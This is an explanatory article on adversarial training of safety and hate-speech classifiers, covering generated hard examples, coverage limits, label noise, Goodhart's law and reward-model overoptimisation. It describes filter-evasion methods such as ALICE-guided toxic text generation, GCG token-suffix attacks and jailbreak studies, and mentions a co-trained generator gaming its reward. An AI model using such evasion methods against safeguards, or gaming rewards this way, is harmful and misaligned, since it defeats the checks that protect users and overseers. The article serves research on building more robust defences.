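# Training classifiers on self-generated adversarial examples: when more hard cases stop improving robustness

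## How the training loop works and how it can stop helping

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as posts that are hateful or not, or chatbot requests that are safe to answer or not. To do this, a person or a program finds inputs that the classifier puts in the wrong category, adds them to the training data with the right labels, and trains the classifier again. Language models can now write thousands of these inputs, so developers can repeat the process as often as their computing budget allows. It is less certain that the classifier also gets better at catching attacks from other sources, and at some point more repetitions may do nothing or do damage.

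### From generated post to retrained classifier

In a training loop for a hate speech classifier, a language model can write posts that the classifier misses, and the classifier can then be trained on them. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) built the writing step with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. The researchers prompted GPT-3 with a few sentences that demean a minority group without using slurs, so that it would write similar ones. Their search procedure, ALICE, then chose each next word by adding two equally weighted scores: the word's probability under GPT-3 and HateBERT's rating of how harmless the sentence was so far. In a comparison on 125 prompts, 26.4% of the sentences from this search fooled HateBERT, against 16.8% from ordinary sampling. The same search can also find harmless sentences that HateBERT wrongly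 flags, if the prompts are harmless and the search favors words that HateBERT rates as toxic.

The next step is to label the posts. A post that gets past the classifier is useful for training only if it really is hateful, and a search for harmless-looking posts finds many harmless ones. Human annotators agreed with the intended label for 67.7% of the posts that GPT-3 wrote from toxic prompts by ordinary sampling, but for only 40.3% of those from ALICE. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained on the intended labels anyway, and their classifiers still improved on most of the human-written test sets they tried. Noisy labels therefore didn't prevent improvement in one round of training, but this doesn't show whether they would when each training set builds on the last.

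Other projects handle the check differently. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), human writers produced the hard posts, other annotators validated them, and disputed entries went to experts. In *CHILLGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Chinese text, the generating model rates the quality of its own output from 1 to 5, and that rating helps sort each sample into one of four difficulty levels. Self-rating is cheap, but a model is a poor judge of its own mistakes.

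In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a filter that screens chatbot conversations in four languages, together with a language model that writes adversarial examples for it. They began with about two million labelled texts. The language model wrote eight new versions of each text, under instructions to preserve whatever made the original safe or unsafe, and each version kept the original's label. The researchers ran the filter on all the new versions, added only the ones it misclassified to the training set, and retrained the filter from scratch on the enlarged set. They also updated the writing model, using the versions that had fooled the filter as examples to prefer and the ones it had classified correctly as examples to avoid. Then they repeated the process. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided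 Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a similar design that uses reinforcement learning to steer the writing model.

The target classifier, or target, is the classifier being repaired. A language model also counts as a target when researchers score its decision to refuse or comply with a request. The generator is whatever supplies the inputs. A hard example is an input that the target currently gets wrong and that goes into the training data. A round is one pass of generating, labelling and training, after which generation resumes against the updated target. In co-training, the generator and target take turns updating against each other, as in Deng and colleagues' system.

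### Who writes the hard examples

Sometimes the target model generates its own adversarial examples. An image classifier's internals can be used to find the small change to a picture that would raise its error most, and a language model can write a harmful request in one turn and decide whether to refuse it in the next. Training a model with itself, or with a copy of itself, is called self-play. The generator and target then have the same knowledge and the same gaps. For example, if a piece of coded slang never appeared in the model's training data, the model can't recognise it and is unlikely to write it either.

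Using a separate model as the generator brings some independence, though how much depends on how that model was trained. Deng and colleagues paired a generator from the Llama family with a much smaller target from the Qwen family, so the two had different developers and weights. Both models still worked from the same seed texts, and any two large language models have probably been trained on much of the same web text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that generated prompts also tend to look too clean, with uniform grammar and overly explicit content, and that a classifier can learn to recognise this style instead of the harm. Its remedy is to have the generator copy the style of a realistic request and write both a harmful prompt and a matching harmless one in that style, so that the classifier can't use style to predict the label.

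Human writers share no weights with the target. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), an early loop for offensive chat messages, had them write three rounds of 1,000 examples each and trained each new model on all the rounds so far. But people who work on one project share instructions and pick up habits. Vidgen and colleagues found that some of their 20 annotators reused templates, changing only the name of the group in a fixed insult, partly because this was an efficient way to exploit a weakness they had found. Their second-round model scored well when every annotator's posts appeared in both the training and test data, but substantially worse on posts by annotators left out of the training data.

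### Robustness and the number that stands in for it

For someone running a classifier, robustness means a low error rate on the attacks that the deployed system will meet. This error rate is the probability that the target classifier f mislabels an input drawn from Q, the population of those attacks, but nobody can draw from Q.

Part of the difficulty is that Q lies in the future and depends on f. People who want to get a post past a filter experiment and copy what worked for others. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a chain: a first classifier, the attacks a₀ that people devise against it, a second classifier trained on a₀, the attacks a₁ against that one, and so on. Whoever trains the second classifier has a₀ but not a₁. Past attacks are also not a clean sample, because a filter's log doesn't distinguish the posts it wrongly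 let through from the rest it let through. And hateful posts are rare enough that many dataset builders find them by keyword search, as Vidgen and colleagues note, which over-represents hate that contains the keywords.

A training loop can measure its own attack success rate, the share of the generator's attempts that make the target err. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat every such rate as a statistical estimate. The quantity being estimated is undefined until someone specifies the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and what counts as success. In practice, an imperfect judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. Their subject is jailbreaking (getting a language model to comply with a harmful request by rewording the request or changing the model's settings), but the argument also applies to training loops. Every round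 has a new target, and under co-training a new generator as well, so the success rates of round one and round four are estimates of different things. A fall in the rate may mean that the target improved, or equally that the generator got worse, for instance through narrowing, a loss of variety in its output as training goes on.

Experiments with human writers show how to tell whether attacks succeed less often because the classifier has improved or because the attackers have got worse. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had people attack a model that judges whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. One group faced a model retrained after each of 20 rounds, and another faced a frozen copy. The writers' success rate fell against the retrained model and stayed roughly level against the frozen one, so the fall had little to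 do with tired writers. In Vidgen and colleagues' project, the writers' success rate fell from 54.7% to 27.7% over four rounds. Those writers grew more skilful as they went, so the figures probably understate how much the classifier improved.

### Goodhart's law

Training pushes the attack success rate down in the expectation that robustness will rise. Goodhart's law is the standard warning against this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this familiar wording. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails on the assumption that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers began cutting off the tails and releasing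 the rats to breed. Officials counted tails as a proxy for dead rats, and the training loop uses its own attack success rate as a proxy for robustness. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four of the distinct mechanisms that the law covers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the law a simple mathematical form. Let G be the true goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them, so that M = G + ξ. For the loop, G is the target's accuracy on attacks from Q and M its accuracy on attacks from its own generator. Now pick out the candidates with the highest M and ask how they do on G. The answer turns on how often ξ takes extreme values:

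- If ξ follows a normal distribution, G and M stay correlated for a long time. The correlation does sink to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.
- If ξ follows an exponential distribution and G has an upper bound, G rises for a while and then stays level, however far M climbs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.
- If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, the correlation among the top candidates turns negative, and further optimisation of M harms G. This is the strong version.

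In the thick-tailed case, they roughly estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can already be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These results mostly assume that ξ is independent of G, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to remove. They also concern selection from a fixed population, whereas a loop trains against a generator that changes. Because they don't establish how ξ is distributed for any actual hate-speech filter, they are more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for predicting which will occur.

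The strong version occurs in machine learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a language model was trained to raise its score from a proxy scorer, while a fixed "gold" scorer stood in for human raters. The proxy score kept climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the gold score as rising with the square root of the model's statistical distance from its starting point and then declining. The experiments had no attacker, so they are only an analogy for the training loop.

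Sinha and colleagues compared several ways of generating attacks by how much training on each one's output improved a classifier's robustness to later rounds of human attacks. Neither a high success rate, clean labels, nor a close resemblance to past human attacks predicted which generator would help most. Training on attacks from methods that had not learned from human examples made the classifiers less robust.

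The training loop can converge and still leave blind spots, which are classifier errors that the loop doesn't detect. Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their loop converges to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither generator nor classifier could do better by changing alone. They take this to mean that the classifier does its best to detect all possible harmful inputs, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The classifier minimises its average error over the texts the generator writes, and a penalty term keeps the generator close to its starting version. In their solution, the generator's new probability for a text is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the classifier's error. A text with an original probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however badly the classifier would handle it, and any error on it goes undetected.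 The loop also misses errors that the labeller shares with the classifier, since nobody records them as errors.

### Three curves and three endings

Telling whether a loop is still helping requires plotting three measurements by round. The first is the success rate of the loop's own generator against the current target, which should fall. The second is accuracy on held-out attacks, which come from a source that supplied no training data. These may be a fixed set collected earlier or adaptive attacks, which are built against the finished target and are a harder test. The third is accuracy on ordinary inputs from people who aren't trying to evade the target. This accuracy drops when the target learns to flag whatever resembles an attack. In a language model, the corresponding fault is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

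In a plateau, accuracy on held-out attacks rises and then flattens. In a divergence, the generator's success rate keeps falling while accuracy on held-out attacks and ordinary inputs stays flat, so only the loop's own figures improve. Both fit the weak version of Goodhart's law. In a reversal, which fits the strong version, accuracy falls on held-out attacks, ordinary inputs or both. One run can pass through all three, and a short run may not show which one it is in. Deng and colleagues report large gains in Spanish and German after one iteration and similar scores for all four languages after the second, where their published curve ends.

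In Vidgen and colleagues' data, the second target model was harder to fool than the first but did worse on two other tests. The writers' success rate fell from 54.7% against the first model to 34.3% against the second. On the test posts from round three, however, the second model scored 62.9 and the first 66.1, on a scale of 100 that weights hateful and harmless posts equally. The second model also did worse on the harmless cases in HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, where it got only 67% right. Neither test is perfectly held out, since some of the same annotators wrote the round-three posts and HateCheck tests for weaknesses similar to those the annotators learned to exploit. The most likely cause is the training data. Writers made up the round-one posts but drew inspiration for the round-three posts from real hate sites, and a model trained on round-one posts alone scored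 92.2 on its own round and 47.7 on round three. The second round's posts, half of them minimal edits that usually turned a hateful post harmless or the reverse, were then added to the training data, and the third model scored 77.0 on the same round-three test.

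## Why theory predicts a limit: coverage and selection

Robustness gains from a training loop should slow even when every part of the loop works as intended, for two reasons. First, the generator can produce only some of the attacks that the classifier will meet, so training on its examples may do little to protect against the rest. Second, as the classifier improves, a growing share of its apparent errors come from mislabeled examples.

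### The floor that coverage sets

Coverage, c, is the share of realistic attacks that resemble something the generator can produce. If the target's error rate is e_in on those attacks and e_out on all others, its error rate on real attacks is

e_real = c · e_in + (1 − c) · e_out

The equation holds for any classifier once we define what counts as a resemblance. To predict anything from it, we must also assume how training changes e_in and e_out.

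Suppose a hate speech filter's generator covers 70% of the posts that people write to evade it, so c = 0.7, and the filter initially misses 40% of evasive posts, whether or not the generator covers them. If each round halves e_in and leaves e_out unchanged, then over three rounds the generator's success rate falls from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, while the error rate on real attacks falls from 40% to 26%, 19% and 15.5%. With more rounds, the error rate on real attacks approaches 12% but can't fall below it, because the filter still misses 40% of the 30% of attacks that the generator doesn't cover.

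A developer who watches only the generator sees a steady halving and has no reason to stop, even though the real improvement shrank from 14 points to 7 to 3.5 over the three rounds. Better coverage would have helped more than extra rounds. With c = 0.8, three rounds would have brought the real error rate down to 12%, which the filter with c = 0.7 never quite reaches, however many rounds are run.

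The example treats c as a constant, but in practice it changes. It shrinks if the generator's output loses variety during training, or when people drop the tricks that no longer work. If evaders had shifted by round three so that the generator covered only half of their posts, the real error rate would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5%, which is worse than the 19% after round two, even though the filter did no worse on any individual post. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a similar assumption. They have no guarantee that future human attacks will resemble past ones, and know only that the same crowdsourcing method produced both.

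The generator's success rate also equals e_in only if the generator writes each covered kind of attack about as often as people do.

Experiments on language models come close to measuring a floor on attack success. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that append a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a text to change a classifier's verdict. The RandomToken attack tries random sets of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the classifier's internals to choose the tokens and is much stronger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the published data for Pythia, a family of open language models. On the main task, spam detection, all 16 runs that trained against GCG brought its success rate down to 10% or less. Training against RandomToken never brought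 GCG's success rate that low, for any model size on any of four tasks, and the lowest rates were 15–35%. Some of those runs may have ended before the rate stopped falling, so the true floor could be lower.

Random sampling would almost never produce the strings that GCG finds, although in principle it could produce any of them. Coverage therefore depends on what the generator finds in a limited number of tries, and a generator that could produce any string can still miss most strong attacks.

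### Spillover and forgetting

Training on covered attacks can also change the target's behavior on uncovered ones. It lowers e_out when the target learns something general about attacks (positive spillover), and raises e_out when new examples displace what the target had learned earlier (negative spillover, or forgetting).

The table gives the invented filter's error rate on real attacks, in per cent, under three assumptions. In the first column of real error rates, e_out stays at 40%. Under positive spillover, e_out falls a quarter of a point for every point e_in falls. Under forgetting, e_out rises two points every round.

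| Round | Generator's success | No spillover | Positive spillover | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 16.8 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 15.5 | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 16.9 |

Positive spillover lowers the floor from 12% to 9% but doesn't remove it. Training on the errors that the generator finds inside the covered region also reduces errors outside it, until the generator has no more to find. The floor would disappear only if e_out kept falling after that point. With forgetting, the real error rate is lowest at round five and then rises by up to 0.6 points a round, even though the generator's success rate keeps halving.

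The direction of spillover seems to depend on the generator and the kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made image classifiers more robust to structural changes in a picture but not to color changes. Howe and colleagues found that larger models often transferred a defense to a new kind of attack better than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues found negative spillover from attacks that weren't based on human examples.

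Forgetting can impose a limit even with complete coverage. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses datasets that grow as people add examples that defeat the latest model. It assumes favourable conditions, in which annotators find every error of each new classifier and a perfect classifier exists. But training is approximate, so each classifier may err on a share ε of its training mix. In the simplest version, that mix weights the starting data and each earlier classifier's errors equally, and all the classifiers vote on the final answer.

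If the starting data match the inputs of interest, the first classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them. Those errors make up half of the next training mix. If the second classifier is also wrong on at most a fraction ε of that mix, it can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of the first classifier's errors, so both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all inputs. Similar reasoning for the other pairs shows that a majority vote of three classifiers has an error rate on the order of ε².

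Further rounds don't improve this guarantee. Each new set of errors dilutes the older ones, and once the mix contains 1/ε sets (20 if ε is 5%), a classifier could fail one of them completely and still be within its allowed error rate. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error rate can stay at ε²/8 or above for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and the votes.

Their proof concerns the worst case, so they also simulated the process by reweighting two existing datasets, CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SNLI (sentence pairs). The average error rate leveled off above zero across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, although a perfect classifier existed. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly. A nested design, with three loops of three rounds each, improves the guarantee to the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of annotation.

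For a generator with real gaps, coverage is probably the tighter limit. With ε at 5%, ε² is 0.25%, which even when multiplied by a generous constant is well below the hypothetical filter's 12%. Forgetting is also easier to treat. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting adversarial language data, recommends training on a mix of such data and ordinary data, and testing on both. In co-training, forgetting can also make the generator and target cycle, so that old attacks work again.

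### Selecting for disagreement selects wrong labels

A loop keeps the inputs on which the target's prediction differs from the label, which can happen because either the prediction or the label is wrong.

Suppose that a generator writes 10,000 posts for a task with two categories, that 3% of the labels are wrong, and that the target misclassifies 5% of the posts, independently of the labelling errors. The target then misclassifies 485 correctly labelled posts, which are the examples the developer wants. It also classifies 285 mislabelled posts correctly, and these enter the hard set because the target disagrees with the label. The hard set therefore has 770 posts, 37% of them mislabelled. The target and the label are both wrong on the other 15 mislabelled posts. With only two categories they must agree, so the loop counts those posts as easy.

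Now let the target improve until it errs on 1% of posts. There are 97 genuine errors left and 297 mislabelled posts, so wrong labels make up 75% of the hard set, although the labelling is no worse than before. With n for the rate of wrong labels and p for the target's error rate, the mislabelled share is

n(1 − p) / [n(1 − p) + p(1 − n)]

and it passes one half when the target becomes more accurate than the labels. The problem is easy to miss early on. At the error rates that the invented filter has on its generator's posts, 40, 20, 10 and 5%, the mislabelled shares are 4, 11, 22 and 37%.

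Label errors also distort the loop's measured success rate, which counts disagreements between the target and the labels. Under these assumptions, the rate equals 3% plus 0.94 times the target's true error rate, so 3% of attacks would appear to succeed even against a flawless target. A developer who responds by running more rounds is training the target to reproduce labelling mistakes. A 3% label error rate is also optimistic for machine-written text, since human annotators rejected about 60% of the labels from ToxiGen's adversarial search.

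Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that a fixed share of the inputs, larger than the training error ε, has random labels. Those inputs soon make up a substantial fraction of the training mix, and classifiers trained on it can do unexpectedly badly on all other inputs.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a sarcastic post can confuse both the labeller and the target. In the extreme case, every wrong label falls on a post that the target also gets wrong. The target that errs on 5% of posts then yields only 200 hard examples, all of them genuine, and the loop misses 300 errors instead of 15. A hard set with few or no wrong labels can therefore be a sign that the loop is missing errors, particularly if the same model writes, labels and classifies the posts.

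Checking labels can greatly reduce the mislabelled share, and only the hard set needs checking, which is 394 posts instead of 10,000 when the target's error rate is 1%. If a second labeller also errs 3% of the time, independently of the first, and the developer keeps only the posts whose labels this person confirms, about 94 genuine errors and 9 mislabelled posts remain. The mislabelled share drops from 75% to 9%. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the share drops only to 61%, so asking the same model twice won't help much.

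Checking labels can remove useful examples. Wallace and colleagues had additional crowd workers verify every label and discarded the examples on which they disagreed, which removed slightly more of the adversarial examples than of the others. Some of the discarded examples may be genuine hard cases that people find difficult too, and losing them lowers coverage. Generation also yields fewer confirmed errors as the target improves. If the target errs on 5% of 10,000 generated posts, about 470 errors are confirmed, compared with 94 if it errs on 1%. *Dynabench* likewise predicts that collection with human writers will become more expensive in later rounds, because fewer attempts fool the model and somebody still has to validate them.

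### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure breaks its connection to the goal. In the paper's basic model, somebody who can't observe the goal G keeps whatever scores above some threshold on the measure M. This kind of selection happens twice in a training loop, first when the developer keeps examples because the target's prediction disagrees with the label, and again when training favors whichever version of the target does best against the generator.

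Wrong labels in the hard set are a case of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* covers the simplest case, where the goal G and the noise are independent and normally distributed. The share of a high score that reflects the goal is then Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). Each round of training removes genuine errors and so shrinks Var(G), while the labelling noise stays the same. With the variances from the example, the formula gives genuine shares of 62% and 25%, close to the 63% and 25% found by counting posts. It applies only loosely, though, because it assumes normally distributed quantities, while errors and labels are yes-or-no.

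Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The coverage floor arises instead because the measure leaves out part of the goal. In the invented example without spillover, the relationship never changes, and each point cut from e_in lowers the real error rate by 0.7 points in every round. Manheim and Garrabrant call such an omission an ignored additional cause and treat it as a source of extra noise or, if the missing part behaves differently in some region, of extremal effects. Forgetting is a better example of extremal Goodhart, since the two error rates begin to move in opposite directions at round five. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate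 because the change is sharp. Forgetting is therefore an imperfect match, since it is gradual in the table.

In causal Goodhart, intervening changes the link between the measure and the goal. Before any training, a generator and a human attacker may exploit the same weakness in a filter, so the success of one predicts the success of the other. If the filter then learns to recognise the generator's style, the generator's success rate falls while the human attackers' rate does not change. The nearest of Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes is metric manipulation, which means setting the measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. In a training loop this happens without anyone intending it, because recognising a style is an easy way to reduce training error.

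The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. People who switch from covered attacks to uncovered ones nearly fit this description, and their switching is why c fell to 0.5 in the example. But the agents in Manheim and Garrabrant's models exploit the measure that the regulator uses, whereas people evading a filter react to the filter and may never have heard of the generator.

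The generator in a co-trained loop fits a different subtype, the cobra effect, in which people game a reward, as Hanoi's rat catchers did with the bounty on tails. If a developer rewards the generator whenever the target classifier disagrees with the label, some of the examples it produces will be mislabeled, such as harmless posts labeled hateful. It is a stretch to call the generator an agent with its own goals, but the remedy is the same as for a bounty, which is to check each submission before rewarding it.

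### Curves from reward-model over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the best-known measurements of how a proxy diverges from the goal it stands for. It compares proxy scores with gold scores, both produced by reward models, which are language models that output a score for an answer. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these choices, then optimised a language model against each proxy. They used either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

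They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. The gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero by d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and comes down more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies with more training data allowed less over-optimisation.

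They attribute the shortfall in α mostly to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Simple regressional noise alone can't explain the curves, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy.

In a training loop, the proxy score corresponds to the target's accuracy on its generator's attacks, and the gold score to its accuracy on real ones. With limited coverage alone, the gold score rises and levels off. It rises and then falls, as in the reward curves, only if there is also forgetting. The analogy also has an important weakness, because the proxy behind the reward curves stays fixed during a run, whereas a training loop renews its attacks every round.

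The closest match to renewed attacks is a calculation in which developers retrain the proxy on fresh labels k times along the way, which raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. For the same total d, going from one retraining to ten adds 2.3βd, and going from ten to twenty adds only 0.7βd. Retraining does not reduce losses already reflected in α. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across retrainings, and the researchers left testing it to future work.

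Later work supports the general shape better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point often lowers the true reward.

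*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also accounts for the amount of training data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K). In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and √log M fitted the peak gold scores with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

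The proof uses an argument similar to the coverage argument. If an answer appears in none of the comparisons, the data contain no information about its quality and choosing it gains nothing on average, so all improvement comes from answers that were compared. But the theorem also requires that the choice of pairs not depend on their quality, and a loop picks its examples because the target fails on them. The paper lists adaptive data collection as an open problem.

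### Fitted laws for adversarial data

Several groups have fitted curves to classifier robustness, though mostly against model size or computing power. Howe and colleagues plotted the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing power the defender used for adversarial training. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their computing power. Larger models shifted the curves in the defender's favor, and the researchers suggest that defense might eventually win if that continues.

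Canale's reanalysis comes nearest to a law for adversarial training. He registered the analysis before looking at any outcomes and estimated how much compute it takes to reduce GCG's success rate on the spam task to 10%. The compute needed grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), and the number of training examples falls as N^−0.42. As a share of pretraining compute, the requirement therefore shrinks as models grow, from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. The smallest models had 60 rounds of training and the largest had five, which probably biases the compute exponent downward. On the four sizes that had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Training and testing used the same attack, so the law describes e_in.

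For ordinary training data, Zimmerli compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found a logarithmic law. Each tenfold increase in data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and each tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied search systems that compare queries and documents as lists of numbers, and found that robustness to attack followed a scaling law in model size and data size only after adversarial training.

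None of these fits gives the error rate on held-out attacks as a function of the number of rounds, which is needed to estimate a floor. Such an estimate would be easy to try. If each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining distance to the floor, three successive error rates x₀, x₁ and x₂ give the floor as (x₀x₂ − x₁²) / (x₀ + x₂ − 2x₁). For the invented filter, rates of 40, 26 and 19% correctly give 12%.

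The estimate is very sensitive to measurement error. On a test of 400 attacks, a rate of 19% has a standard error of about two points. If the third measurement had been 21%, the estimated floor would be 18%, and if it had been 17%, the floor would be under 1%. With 10,000 held-out attacks, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and an error of that size in either direction would put the floor between about 10% and 13.5%.

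## Rounds of attacks written by people

Human writers don't have the same gaps as the target classifier, so rounds of human-written attacks are a useful comparison for rounds in which a model writes its own hard examples. If robustness gains shrink with human-written attacks too, shared gaps can't fully explain why they shrink.

People and models seem to find different kinds of attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and Llama 3.3, an open language model, rewrote short accounts of personal events so that an automated lie detector would misjudge them. They had up to ten tries and saw the detector's verdict after each one. People made true accounts look false in 52.2% of cases, compared with only 4.2% for Llama. Llama made false accounts look true in 90.6% of cases, compared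 with 52.7% for people. The researchers didn't retrain the detector, but training it only on Llama's attacks would probably have done little to protect it against true accounts rewritten to look false.

Most experiments with several rounds of retraining date from 2019 to 2021, and their target models were far smaller than current language models.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues ran their loop for 20 rounds, while most earlier projects stopped by the third. The task was natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether a sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a passage (the premise). To make so many rounds affordable, they used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books on subjects from yellow fever to the life of Michael Faraday.

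One group attacked the fixed model, another attacked the updated model, and a third saw no model, which is the usual way to collect such data. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses a round. Workers who attacked a model earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled it and passed the label check, which required all three checkers to agree or, failing that, four out of five. Of the 11,000 hypotheses each group wrote, 7,684 remained for the group that saw no model, 7,102 for the fixed-model group and 6,911 for the updated-model group.

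Eight researchers then wrote 1,000 test hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, with no model to attack. Crowd workers also labelled these, and the team dropped the 21 that too many workers got wrong. On the rest, people were right 93.2% of the time.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate classifier. Its accuracy soon leveled off, while adversarial data brought larger gains in the later rounds. After round 20, the classifier trained on data written to fool an updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The classifier trained on data written to fool a fixed model scored between the two, and the differences were statistically significant. Part of the gain therefore came from asking people to fool a model, and part from updating that model.

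Variety probably explains much of the second part. In samples of equal size, the hypotheses written against the updated model contained 25,600 distinct word pairs, while the ordinary data contained 23,300. Their sentences also grew more complex from round to round. The hypotheses written against the fixed model were more alike, perhaps because writers could reuse a trick that still worked.

Some of the gain was specific to the target model. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different language model, on both datasets. It scored 85.8% with the data written against updated models and 83.1% with the ordinary data. This is a 16% reduction in errors, compared with 26% for the target model.

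The team stopped after 20 rounds because validation accuracy was beginning to level off. By then the classifier had trained on about 700 examples for each paragraph and was still almost nine points below human accuracy.

The fall in the writers' success rate shows only that the target became harder for these workers to fool on these paragraphs. It doesn't show how the target would do on other paragraphs or against someone who tries for longer. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a more recent test in which 127 people repeatedly attacked GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after it was trained on a dataset that teaches language models to obey the right instruction when instructions conflict. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. But they made more attempts after the training, 52 per task instead of 33, and still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. A developer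 who looked only at the rate per attempt would underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

### Whether more rounds cure narrow gains

Wallace and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to a discouraging result from the same year. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with no model or with a bonus for fooling one of two models, BERT and ELECTRA. Everyone wrote five questions per passage. The researchers ran a single round and then trained classifiers on equal amounts of each kind of data. (Their models pick out the answer in the passage, so they classify stretches of text.)

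Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. RoBERTa, a third model, gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the questions in one older adversarial set after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 question sets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. When BERT was the model being trained, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 sets, by more than ten points on six of them. DROP, whose questions were also collected adversarially, was an exception for several models.

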